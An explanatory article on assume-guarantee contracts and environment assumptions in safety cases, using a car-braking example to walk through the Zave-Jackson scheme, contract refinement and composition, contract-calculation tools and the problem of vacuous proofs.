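# Assume-guarantee contracts and environment assumptions in safety cases

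## What does a proof about a component leave to its environment?

An assume-guarantee contract specifies how one part of a larger system will behave if its surroundings behave as assumed. Engineers write such contracts because many systems are too large to analyse in one piece. A proof can show that the specified behaviour follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Somebody has to argue for those separately, usually in a document called a safety case, and mostly by informal means such as tests, experience and expert judgement.

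A *component* is a part of a system with a defined boundary, about which someone proves or claims something. Its *environment* is everything outside the boundary that affects it, including other components, hardware, people and the physical world. The boundary depends on what one is building. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of an operating-system kernel, the core program that manages a computer's resources. For the kernel's developers, the environment includes the other programs running on the same machine. A *specification* states what the component must do at its boundary, in terms of the signals that pass in and out. A *proof* is a derivation in formal logic from stated premises to a conclusion, and for software, a program often checks the steps.

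A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators ask for one in parts of aviation, rail, road transport and medicine. Safety cases are a kind of assurance case, which Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them in steps. Each step supports a claim with evidence or with subclaims. Rushby does not expect the whole case to be a proof, because some steps give strong reasons for a conclusion that could still be wrong.

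### Domain knowledge, specification, requirement

A much-used scheme for keeping these things apart comes from two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave recalls that the pair felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better, among them what a requirement means. Their answer matured into a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". It works with three kinds of statement:

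- The requirement *R* is a condition in the environment that the customer wants the system to bring about.
- The domain knowledge *E* describes how the environment behaves whatever the component does.
- The specification *S* is a condition on the component's behaviour at the boundary, which a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment.

*R* and *S* express wishes, and *E* expresses supposed facts. Zave and Jackson borrowed two words from grammar for this, optative and indicative. In the wording of University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the paper's definitions, an indicative statement describes the environment "as it would be without or in spite of the machine". The three belong together as follows:

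*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

In words: from the domain knowledge and the specification together, one can derive the requirement.

In Jackson's example, a customer wants a lift car to stop at the floor where somebody pressed the button. The control program can only switch a motor and read sensors in the shaft, so it relies on facts about the equipment to stop the car in the right place. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. The program therefore runs the motor upwards, waits for the sensor to come on, and cuts the power. The car coasts 8 inches and halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear in the winding gear let the car coast 12 inches, it would halt almost 4 inches above the floor, even though the program had met its specification.

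Jackson insisted that *R* must follow from *E* and *S* with no further knowledge of the environment. Any extra fact about lifts that the derivation needs is an assertion about the world, so it belongs in *E*. Someone who has never seen a lift can then check the derivation, but not whether *E* is true.

Nobody can check *E* in the same way either because, Jackson argues, a computer's makers have built it so that a formal description of it is reliable for practical purposes, and nobody has done the same for the rest of the world. Any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Part of *E* is also a forecast, because it has to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, and new systems change habits, skills and traffic patterns.

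### A car that brakes for an obstacle

A car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The component is the program that decides when to brake. Its specification *S* is to trigger full braking when the measured distance to the obstacle falls to 24.75 m. The requirement *R* is that the car comes to rest at least 2 m short of the obstacle. The domain knowledge *E* contains three bounds:

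- The measured distance is wrong by at most 1 m.
- The brakes reach full force at most 0.2 s after the trigger.
- From then until it stands still, the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more.

The proof is short. At the trigger the sensor reads 24.75 m, so the true distance is at least 23.75 m. During the delay the car covers at most 15 × 0.2 = 3 m, which leaves 20.75 m. A car that brakes from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, here 225/12 = 18.75 m. That leaves 2 m. (Read in the other direction, 18.75 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 24.75, which is where the trigger distance comes from.)

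Now suppose it rains, and the wet road allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s². Tyre grip limits deceleration to the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). *OSC2Runner* (2026), which describes a tool for testing automated vehicles in simulation, uses a coefficient of 0.4 for wet asphalt. That gives a limit of 0.4 × 9.81, or about 3.9 m/s², so 4 m/s² is plausible.

| Worst case | Deceleration 6 m/s² | Deceleration 4 m/s² |
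| --- | --- | --- |
| True distance at the trigger | 23.75 m | 23.75 m |
| Distance left at full braking | 20.75 m | 20.75 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 18.75 m | 28.13 m |
| Result | stops 2 m short | hits the obstacle |

The car hits the obstacle at √(225 − 2 × 4 × 20.75) = √59, or about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). Even with the sensor error entirely in its favour and no delay, it would have 25.75 m to stop in and would still hit the obstacle at about 4.4 m/s. The margin does absorb small shortfalls in deceleration, since in the worst case the car touches the obstacle only when deceleration drops below about 5.4 m/s².

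The theorem is still true after the crash, and its proof contains no mistake. It has the form "if *E* holds and the program meets *S*, then *R*". *E* does not hold on the wet road, so nothing follows from the theorem about where the car stops.

A different error would make the theorem itself false. Suppose the engineer had forgotten the delay, set the trigger at 21.75 m, and claimed the same 2 m of clearance from the same three bounds. On a dry road, with every bound satisfied, the car could then have only 17.75 m left when full braking began, need 18.75 m to stop, and hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. A proof-checking program would reject the derivation, and the engineer could correct it without a road test.

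Formal proof is also good at exposing some missing premises. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, shows this with a bouncing ball. The claim that a ball released at height *H* stays between the ground and *H* is not valid as a formula, because a ball that starts with some upward speed, for instance, rises above *H*. Platzer's repaired version adds that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards, and that the ball bounces back at the speed at which it landed. The braking proof also needs such premises. The obstacle must not move, and the car must be far enough away when the sensor first detects it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the prover Platzer describes to prove that a controlled car keeps its distance from another car in its lane. The proof excludes every starting state in which a crash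 is already unavoidable. But a failed proof can only reveal missing premises about quantities in the model. If the modeller wrote "deceleration is at least 6 m/s²" and left out the weather, no failed proof will reveal that the figure may not hold in rain.

### What would support "at least 6 m/s² on this road"?

We can check the theorem by checking its derivation, but the natural way to check the claim about the road is to brake on it. In *Vehicle Deceleration Levels during Wet-to-Dry Transitions on an Asphalt Surface*, Ahrens, Arnold and colleagues (2026) wetted an asphalt road and repeatedly braked two modern cars with anti-lock brakes as hard as possible while it dried. The two cars averaged 0.902 g and 0.962 g on the dry surface, where g is gravitational acceleration, and 0.787 g and 0.818 g (7.7 and 8.0 m/s²) on the wet one. For those cars on that road, the 6 m/s² assumption seems to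 hold comfortably even when the surface is wet.

Other figures suggest the opposite. The Contact Patch, a website on vehicle mechanics, puts the friction available for braking at about 1.0 on a good dry road and about 0.5 in the wet, which would cap wet-road deceleration near 4.9 m/s². Age may explain part of the gap. Miller, King and Siegmund (2025), in *Decelerations for Vehicles with Anti-Lock Brake Systems (ABS) during Wet-to-Dry Transitions*, found that their late-model cars braked harder on wet roads than the values crash investigators have traditionally used. Road surface and tyres also matter, so knowing that a road is wet is not enough to tell whether the assumption holds, even if it held in a test on another wet road. The premise is also a minimum, so supporting it with published averages requires an argument that accounts for worn tyres, oil, leaves and ice, and for how much worse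 the worst stop is than the typical one.

The word "deceleration" is also ambiguous. In one simulated run in *OSC2Runner*, a car braking from 80 km/h on the 0.4 surface peaked at 3.5 m/s². Using that peak in the stopping formula gives a distance of 70.5 m, but the simulated car needed 125.4 m. The formula requires a deceleration that lasts from full braking to standstill, and a peak value in a test report is not evidence of that. Jackson asked developers to attach a written recognition rule, a "designation", to every basic term in a description of the environment, so that people could tell when the term applies. The cautionary example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and Jackson counts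 the confusion among the accident's contributing causes.

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguishes *logic doubt*, which is doubt about the reasoning, from *epistemic doubt*, which is doubt about what people know of the system and its surroundings. Software can remove most logic doubt, but removing epistemic doubt takes human experience and insight. A formal verification generally takes its premises as given, while a safety case has to justify that they are true of the actual system. Rushby illustrates this with a machine-checked version of the ontological argument, a formally correct proof that God exists. Most readers of that proof will question its premises rather than its inference steps. Rushby also advises stating knowledge about the environment as simple limits. A detailed simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact deceleration in given circumstances,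 but people can settle their doubts about a simple bound, such as a maximum stopping distance or a minimum deceleration of 6 m/s², more easily than doubts about all the equations behind the simulation.

Some evidence suggests that things go wrong on the epistemic side. Rushby wrote in 2013 that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft originated in flawed system-level requirements, or in mismatches between those and the software's own top-level requirements. Aircraft software gets unusually careful checking, so the pattern is probably less consistent elsewhere. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its developers' *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes on trust, including working hardware, some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor, and the code that starts the kernel. It advises anyone who worries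 about the proof to worry about these assumptions first.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the Zave-Jackson scheme to an automated braking system with a machine-learned pedestrian detector, and sorts the repairs for a false assumption by which of the three statements changes. For the car on the wet road, changing *S* could mean triggering the brakes at about 34.1 m, which restores the 2 m of clearance at 4 m/s². Changing *E* would mean keeping the car off roads where it cannot brake at 6 m/s², and someone must then enforce that restriction. Changing *R* would mean tolerating some collisions.

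An assumption about the environment can be stated and checked only if somebody has noticed it. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the driver wants to set off. It infers this from rising engine speed, on the assumption that engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator. The derivation is correct, but the assumption is false. On a hot day the air conditioning starts, engine speed rises, and the handbrake comes off. Van Lamsweerde also discusses an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The logic of its braking system may have rested on the unstated assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn exactly when it is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres ride up on a film of water.

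For each assumption in a proof, a safety case should contain an environment claim, which states that the assumption holds where people will use the system. Each claim needs its own support. Rushby suspected that justifying the items on a list of such claims would be much easier than showing that the list is complete. For every proof on which someone's safety depends, this leaves the practical questions of how people identify its environment claims, who must support them, and whether this work finds the weak claims or mainly records those that everyone already had in mind.

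## What is an assume-guarantee contract, and how do contracts combine?

Some assumptions in a proof about a component concern other components. The braking program relies on the distance sensor being wrong by at most 1 m, and the sensor's supplier can promise that. Formally, an assume-guarantee contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is an assumption about the environment and *G* is a guarantee by the component. When every part of a system has a contract, engineers can calculate which assumptions the parts satisfy for one another and which are left for the safety case.

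### From preconditions to contracts

The idea began in the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare described terminating programs by what must be true before and after they run. A Hoare triple {*P*} *c* {*Q*} means that if the precondition *P* holds when the program *c* starts, the postcondition *Q* holds when it finishes. For a square-root routine, *P* might be that the input is not negative, and *Q* that the result squared equals the input.

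Bertrand Meyer turned this into a way of designing software. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes how Meyer's programming language Eiffel attached preconditions and postconditions to each operation of a class, a reusable unit of code. When a more specialised class replaces another, Meyer's rule allows it to weaken the preconditions and strengthen the postconditions, but not the reverse. Code that worked with the old class then works with the new one.

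A precondition describes only the state when a program starts, which is not enough when other programs running at the same time can change the same variables. Cliff Jones added *rely* and *guarantee* conditions for this case. A rely condition states what interference a program assumes from its environment while it runs, and a guarantee condition states what the program itself may do to the shared variables (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, *Contracts for System Design*, 2018). For example, a program that reads a shared counter might rely on other programs never decreasing the counter, and guarantee that it never does so either.

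Cars and aircraft also involve quantities such as speed, temperature and elapsed time, which change whether or not a program acts on them. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) sets out mathematical foundations for contracts on such systems. The 2018 monograph generalises the theory by defining a contract as two sets, its correct implementations and its legal environments. It doesn't specify how to write those sets down, so the same operations work for function, timing or energy use.

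Benveniste and colleagues wrote their monograph with supply chains in mind. A carmaker buys parts from companies that use different methods and tools, and they blame much late redesign on incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a part will operate, such as missing failure rates or missing information about interference through shared resources. A contract provides a place to state this information and makes clear which company is responsible for each condition.

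### Behaviours, implementations and environments

The theory starts from a set of *behaviours*, each of which is one possible run of the system, described by the values of all the relevant variables. Incer Romeo's example is an amplifier whose output equals its input. A behaviour is a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*), or a pair of functions of time if time matters, and the amplifier is the set of all pairs with *y* = *x*. For the car, a behaviour could be one approach to an obstacle, with values for the visibility, the sensor error, the brake delay, the deceleration and the final gap.

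A component is the set of behaviours it allows. It does not restrict unrelated variables, so the sensor allows any deceleration. Connecting two components means taking the intersection of their sets, because a run of the whole system must be one that both components allow.

*A* and *G* are also sets of behaviours, which gives exact definitions of the two ways to satisfy a contract:

- An environment is valid if every behaviour it allows lies in *A*.
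- An implementation *M* is valid if every behaviour it allows that lies in *A* also lies in *G*. In symbols, *M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

A sensor contract might assume clear air and guarantee an error of at most 1 m. Fog violates the assumption, so a foggy environment is invalid under this contract. A sensor that reports nonsense in fog is therefore a valid implementation, as long as its error stays within 1 m in clear air.

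Different pairs of assumption *A* and guarantee *G* can have the same valid implementations and the same valid environments. Suppose an amplifier's contract assumes that the input *i* is smaller than 2 in magnitude and guarantees that the output equals the input. Adding either "and |*i*| < 2" or "or |*i*| ≥ 2" to the guarantee doesn't change which amplifiers satisfy the contract. Theorists usually choose the largest of these equivalent guarantees, *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* is the set of behaviours outside *A*. In logical terms, they replace *G* with "*A* implies *G*". A contract in this form is called *saturated*.

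Saturation gives each contract a single standard form and makes the formulas below much shorter, but it is a poor way to write contracts for people to read. The saturated amplifier contract guarantees that the output equals the input or the input is at least 2 in magnitude, and the second condition is of no use to anyone building an amplifier. Readers also cannot recover the designer's original guarantee from the saturated set alone. Incer Romeo prefers the original wording for communicating specifications.

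Although the saturated guarantee is already an implication, a contract still needs *A* to state what the environment must satisfy. Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta explain this in *OCRA*, a paper on a tool for checking contracts. In much other work on assume-guarantee reasoning, the pair means only "if *A* holds, then *G* holds". Under a contract, if the environment violates *A*, the component does not belong in that system, even though the component has not violated its guarantee.

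Cimatti and Tonetta's *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design* shows why it matters whether a condition goes in the assumption or the guarantee. Its example is a wheel-braking system with a primary control unit, a backup, and a switch that passes on the command from one of them. An earlier published contract for the switch assumed that the primary unit is always selected, and guaranteed that its command gets through within 0.25 time units. A corrected contract assumes nothing, and guarantees that *if* the primary unit is always selected, its command gets through within 0.25 time units. The same switches satisfy both contracts. But the braking system does not meet the first contract's assumption, because the switch is there for the case where the primary unit fails. Cimatti and Tonetta's program found the error by producing a run in which the primary unit was not selected.

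### When one contract can replace another

*Refinement* is the relation by which one contract can replace another because it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For saturated contracts, (*A*₁, *G*₁) refines (*A*₂, *G*₂) when

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ and *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₂

The two inclusions run in opposite directions, as in Meyer's rule for classes. Every environment that suited the old contract suits the new one, and every implementation of the new contract also implements the old one. If the contracts are not saturated, each *G* must be replaced with *G* ∪ ¬*A* before comparing them. The two switch contracts have the same saturated guarantee, but the corrected contract's assumption allows more environments, so it refines the earlier contract and not vice versa.

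In the braking example, a controller contract that assumes a deceleration of at least 4 m/s² and still guarantees 2 m of clearance refines one that assumes at least 6 m/s², provided the other assumptions are the same. They may differ, because a controller designed for 4 m/s² has to brake earlier, so the sensor must detect the obstacle from about 35 m away. If the old contract assumed detection only from 26 m, the new one does not refine it, because the new assumption about the sensor is stronger, even though the one about deceleration is weaker.

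### Composition

*Composition* derives the contract of a combined system from the contracts of its parts. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, define it by a principle that they credit to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. The composed contract is the strongest one, in the order of refinement, that meets three conditions:

- Any implementation of the first contract, connected to any implementation of the second, implements the composed contract.
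- Any implementation of the first contract, together with any valid environment of the whole, is a valid environment for the second.
- The same holds with the first and second contracts exchanged.

For saturated contracts, the result is:

- guarantee: *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂
- assumption: (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

The guarantee is easy to understand, since both parts keep their promises. The assumption takes a short derivation. Let *X* be the set of behaviours that the world outside the system allows. The loosest valid implementation of the first contract is *G*₁ itself, so the second part has a valid environment whenever *X* ∩ *G*₁ ⊆ *A*₂. That means every behaviour in *X* lies either in *A*₂ or outside *G*₁. By the same argument for the other part, every behaviour in *X* lies either in *A*₁ or outside *G*₂. The largest *X* that satisfies both is

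(*A*₂ ∪ ¬*G*₁) ∩ (*A*₁ ∪ ¬*G*₂)

When both contracts are saturated, everything outside *G*₁ lies in *A*₁, and everything outside *G*₂ lies in *A*₂. Multiplying out the brackets then gives the assumption in the list.

If neither part helped meet the other's assumptions, the outside world would have to satisfy *A*₁ and *A*₂ in full. The term ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) weakens this requirement by adding to the composed assumption the behaviours that cannot occur while both parts meet their guarantees. Suppose *G*₁ excludes every behaviour in which some condition of *A*₂ fails. The composed assumption then admits those behaviours, since the first part already prevents them, and the outside world does not have to.

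Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a paper on a program that calculates with contracts, write the same assumption for contracts that are not saturated:

(*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ (*A*₁ ∩ ¬*G*₁) ∪ (*A*₂ ∩ ¬*G*₂)

They call *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ the stem because it contains the behaviours in which both components' assumptions hold. The other two terms are failure terms, each containing the behaviours in which a component's assumption held but the component did not meet its guarantee.

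### The braking example again

Give the sensor and the controller a contract each, and leave aside the premises about the obstacle standing still, the car's speed and the starting distance:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | the air is clear | the measured distance is wrong by at most 1 m |
| Controller | the measured distance is wrong by at most 1 m; the brakes reach full force within 0.2 s; the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more | the car stops at least 2 m short |
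| Both together | the air is clear; the brakes reach full force within 0.2 s; the car decelerates at 6 m/s² or more | the car stops at least 2 m short |

We can check the last row by considering any behaviour with clear air and with the brake delay and deceleration within their bounds. If the sensor error is at most 1 m, both parts' assumptions hold, and the behaviour lies in the stem. If the error is larger, the sensor failed despite clear air, so the behaviour lies in a failure term. Either way, the behaviour is in the composed assumption. If both parts meet their contracts, clear air gives the error bound, which together with the two brake figures gives the 2 m.

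The error bound is no longer on the list of assumptions because the sensor's guarantee *discharges* it. Discharging an assumption means giving grounds for it, through another component's guarantee, a proof, or evidence and argument. No component in the table discharges clear air, brake delay or deceleration, so these three become environment claims in the safety case. If a brake supplier's contract guaranteed full force within 0.2 s, the delay would also leave the list, and any assumptions the supplier made about fluid pressure or maintenance would replace it.

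The calculation uses only the contracts, so somebody still has to show that the sensor in the car meets its contract. For a physical device, most of that evidence comes from testing. The guarantee also has to match the assumption exactly. If a supplier promises an error below 1 m in 99% of readings, that does not meet the controller's assumption, and the error bound stays on the list of assumptions.

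Designers often work in the opposite direction, from a contract for the whole system to contracts for its parts. For a system with *n* parts, Cimatti and Tonetta reduce the correctness of the split to *n* + 1 logical checks. One check is that the parts' saturated guarantees together imply the system's saturated guarantee. The others, one for each part, are that the system's assumption and the other parts' saturated guarantees imply that part's assumption. For the car, all three checks succeed. If the designer had left clear air out of the system's contract, the check on the sensor's assumption would fail, because nothing about brakes implies that the air is clear. These checks can therefore reveal a missing environment claim, provided somebody wrote the condition into at least one part's contract.

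### Conjunction and quotient

A component may have to satisfy several contracts at once. Their *conjunction* is the loosest single contract that refines them all, and for two saturated contracts it is (*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂, *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂). Suppose one controller contract guarantees that the car stops 2 m short of an obstacle if it decelerates at 6 m/s² or more, and another guarantees that it hits the obstacle at no more than 8 m/s if it decelerates at 4 m/s² or more. The conjunction assumes only that the car decelerates at 4 m/s² or more, and the controller must meet each guarantee whenever its original assumption holds. Merging is a different operation for cases where both assumptions must hold together, such as when one team specifies what a circuit computes and another specifies how fast.

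The union and intersection in these formulas are easy to swap by mistake. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) used the proof assistant Coq to prove that conjunction, as defined in their code, is the loosest contract that refines both of the contracts being combined. However, the definition printed in the paper swaps the two symbols.

The *quotient* specifies what a missing part must do, given a contract for the whole system and a contract for the existing parts. It is the loosest contract that completes the system, so it leaves the maker of the missing part as much freedom as possible. According to *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, industry generally tackles this problem with heuristics. For saturated contracts, if (*A*, *G*) is the system contract and (*A*′, *G*′) is the contract for the existing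 parts, the missing part may assume *A* ∩ *G*′ and must guarantee *G* ∩ *A*′ whenever that assumption holds.

If the last row of the braking table is the target and the controller is the existing part, the quotient is the contract for the missing sensor. Under this contract, the sensor may assume clear air, the two brake figures, and a controller that meets its contract, and it must keep the error within 1 m. The sensor contract in the table refines the quotient because it guarantees the same error bound and assumes only clear air.

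### What the tools calculate

The exact formulas become unwieldy after a few compositions because the results grow longer and still mention internal variables, such as the sensor error. Pacti avoids this by giving up some exactness. Exact composition yields the strongest contract that is certain to hold for the combined system, so any looser contract also holds. Pacti returns a looser contract that mentions only the system's external inputs and outputs, written as a list of assumptions and a list of guarantees. However, the result can depend on the order in which an engineer combines the parts. The version that Incer and colleagues describe also rejects two components that feed each other's inputs when the assumptions of both depend on those inputs.

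Pacti first worked with linear inequalities, and *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) still describes them as the form it supports. For linear inequalities, refinement is *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether one contract refines another. The algorithm can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether one region bounded by flat surfaces lies inside another.

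The braking proof does not quite fit this form, because the stopping distance *v*²/2*a* is not linear in the deceleration *a*. At a fixed speed of 15 m/s, an engineer could assume a stopping distance of at most 18.75 m instead of a deceleration of at least 6 m/s². The clearance is then the sensor reading, minus the error, minus 15 times the delay, minus the stopping distance, which is linear. The limit on stopping distance is also the sort of simple limit that Rushby recommends for expressing knowledge about the environment.

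Many requirements concern the order and timing of events, which inequalities between fixed quantities cannot express. OCRA, a tool by Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, accepts contracts in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The designer supplies contracts for the system and its parts, and OCRA checks whether the parts' contracts refine the system's. It does not compute a composition or a quotient.

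Kastenbaum and colleagues point out that refinement is decidable only if inclusion between the underlying sets is decidable. Inclusion is decidable for ordinary linear temporal logic, where variables are true or false and time advances in steps. OCRA's full language also covers quantities that change continuously, such as a train's speed. For that language the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can settle every case. OCRA therefore searches for a counterexample of limited length. Finding one proves the proposed refinement wrong, but the refinement may still be wrong if the search finds none.

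The search still finds real mistakes. In the wheel-braking system, Cimatti and Tonetta first defined the combined control unit as valid when the primary *and* the backup were valid. Their prototype produced a run in which a single fault in the backup made the whole unit invalid, although the system was supposed to tolerate one fault. They changed "and" to "or". After the corrections, the program searched for counterexamples of up to ten steps and found none, in a few seconds. This is good evidence for the refinement, but a safety case should not call it a proof.

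Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended Pacti to a restricted temporal logic called GR(1). A GR(1) contract can state what holds at the start, what always holds, and what happens infinitely often. They knew of no earlier tool that could calculate compositions and quotients of temporal contracts in terms of outside variables alone. Pacti's refinement check for GR(1) has the opposite weakness to OCRA's search, in that a success proves that one contract refines another but a failure is inconclusive.

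The calculated contracts are sound but sometimes stricter or looser than they need to be. Narter and colleagues tested the step that removes internal variables on thousands of random problems and found no unsound results. The step was exact on 78.6% of the nontrivial problems in the direction used for guarantees, and on 35.3% in the direction used for assumptions. Someone who copies a calculated assumption into a safety case may therefore have to argue for more than the system needs.

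Their main example is also an emergency-braking system. A supervisor program reads the distance *d* to an obstacle and commands a speed, which the vehicle follows to within 0.5 m/s. A warning is active when the obstacle is between 10 and 15 m away, and an urgent signal is active at 10 m or less. When neither is active, the supervisor may command any speed from *d*/10 to *d*/5. The vehicle's contract assumes that a command to keep moving is at least 2 m/s, but between 15 and 20 m the supervisor may command less, which violates that assumption. Pacti's composition of the two contracts adds an assumption that neither contained, namely that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever no signal is active.

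Since no signal is active beyond 15 m, this assumption means that the obstacle is never between 15 and 20 m away. By the bounds in the calculated contract, a car that starts a one-second step 20 m or more from a stationary obstacle ends it at least 15.5 m away, so it cannot skip that range. The assumption is therefore false for any car that keeps approaching a stationary obstacle, and no track test could support it. Narter and colleagues show that it is the weakest condition under which every command the supervisor may give in clear conditions suits the vehicle, so it is not a product of Pacti's approximations. Most of the numbers in the example are only illustrative, but a designer who got this result for a real car would have to change the supervisor's contract or the vehicle's.

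## When does a valid contract proof establish little?

By keeping its distance, a car can satisfy the assumption that Pacti calculated, that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 m away. Some assumptions are worse because nothing can satisfy them, and a contract with such an assumption is very easy to prove.

### Assumptions that cannot all hold

Suppose two engineers each add an assumption to the braking contract. One assumes that the car needs at most 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s. The other, thinking of wet roads, assumes that the car never brakes harder than 4 m/s². Each assumption is reasonable alone, but no car satisfies both, because a car that brakes no harder than 4 m/s² needs at least 28.1 m to stop from that speed.

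The set *A* is now empty, so *M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G* holds for every implementation *M* and every guarantee *G*. A controller that never brakes therefore meets the contract, as does one that accelerates into the obstacle. A prover would also confirm a guarantee of 200 m clearance. Such a contract is *vacuous*, meaning that components satisfy it only because its assumption can never be true.

Composition exposes some vacuous contracts. If one part has an impossible assumption, no other part can discharge it, so it stays on the list of undischarged assumptions until somebody tries to support it. A vacuous contract for the whole system is harder to notice. Its assumption is the empty set and its saturated guarantee contains every behaviour, so every other contract refines it. Any collection of parts therefore passes all *n* + 1 of Cimatti and Tonetta's checks.

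The remedy is a consistency check, in which a solver searches for one behaviour that satisfies all the assumptions together. If the assumptions are linear inequalities, linear programming either finds suitable values or shows that none exist. For the original braking contract, a sensor error of 0.5 m, a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s² satisfy all its assumptions.

When the assumptions involve richer mathematics, a solver may be unable to search for an example that satisfies them, and a contradiction between them can be hard to see. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a case from a translation of a mathematical reference work into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The theorem concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral in one quadrant of the complex plane. The reference work lists these zeros by increasing absolute value. The Lean version instead assumed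 that the list contains all of them and that their real parts increase. No list can satisfy both assumptions, because the real parts get arbitrarily close to 0, so whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part. Language models compared the two versions and judged the translation faithful, and Lean accepted the proof.

A mechanical test caught the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the same proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The test needs a finished proof, and it misses any contradiction that the proof does not use. It also raises false alarms. Expert review confirmed 4 of its 12 flags on one set of research-level statements as real defects. Still, checking 12 flags by hand takes little effort compared with the harm that relying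 on an empty theorem could do.

Even consistent assumptions may never hold in the system being checked. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant first formally defined this problem in 1994 and called it antecedent failure. The statement "whenever *p*, then *q*" is true of any model in which *p* never happens. If a faulty sensor never reports less than 30 m, then "whenever the reading falls to 24.75 m, the car brakes" is true even if the car has no brakes. To rule this out, the checker has to produce a run in which *p* happens.

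Some verification tools now check for vacuity. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* include one for rules that pass because they exclude every model, and another for redundant assumptions. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) presents a similar tool for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On 252 test programs, the tool was precise at identifying vacuous proofs and unnecessary preconditions. An unnecessary precondition doesn't make a proof wrong, but in a safety case it becomes an environment claim that somebody has to support for no benefit.

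A contract proof also establishes little if the guarantee excludes nothing, because every component then satisfies it in every environment. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes Dafny programs for simple coding tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answer was correct. The method's example prompt contains no postcondition, so the model was following its instructions. A weak postcondition establishes little more. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only a non-negative result. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass.

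### When two components rely on each other

In the braking example, the controller relied on the sensor and the sensor relied only on clear air. Often the reliance runs both ways. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show the difficulty with two one-line programs. One controls a variable *c* and the other a variable *d*. Both variables start at 0, and each program does nothing except copy the other's variable into its own. Now give the programs either of two pairs of contracts:

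- *Always 0*: the first program guarantees that *c* is always 0, assuming that *d* is always 0. The second guarantees the same of *d*, assuming it of *c*.
- *Eventually 1*: the first program guarantees that *c* eventually equals 1, assuming that *d* eventually does. The second guarantees the same of *d*, assuming it of *c*.

The programs meet both pairs of contracts, and each guarantee matches the other program's assumption. Dropping the assumptions and keeping the guarantees gives the right answer for "always 0" but the wrong one for "eventually 1", because both variables stay at 0 forever.

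"Always 0" is a *safety property*, which means that any violation happens at a definite instant. (The word "safety" is narrower here than in "safety case".) The first program to change its variable would break its guarantee while its assumption still held. "Eventually 1" is a *liveness property*, which no finite stretch of a run can violate, since the 1 might still come, so neither program is ever the first to fail. Abadi and Lamport call violations of liveness properties "sins of omission".

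Even for safety properties, the argument needs more than two if-then statements. As Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, point out, "if *E* then *M*" and "if *M* then *E*" do not together establish either *E* or *M*. Both statements are true when *E* and *M* are both false. The contract algebra handles this correctly. Putting the contracts (*E*, *M*) and (*M*, *E*) into Pacti's composition formula gives

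(*E* ∩ *M*) ∪ (*E* ∩ ¬*M*) ∪ (*M* ∩ ¬*E*) = *E* ∪ *M*

so the composed contract still assumes that at least one of the two conditions holds, and somebody has to establish that from outside. The mistake comes from people who cross off an assumption as soon as they see it among another component's guarantees.

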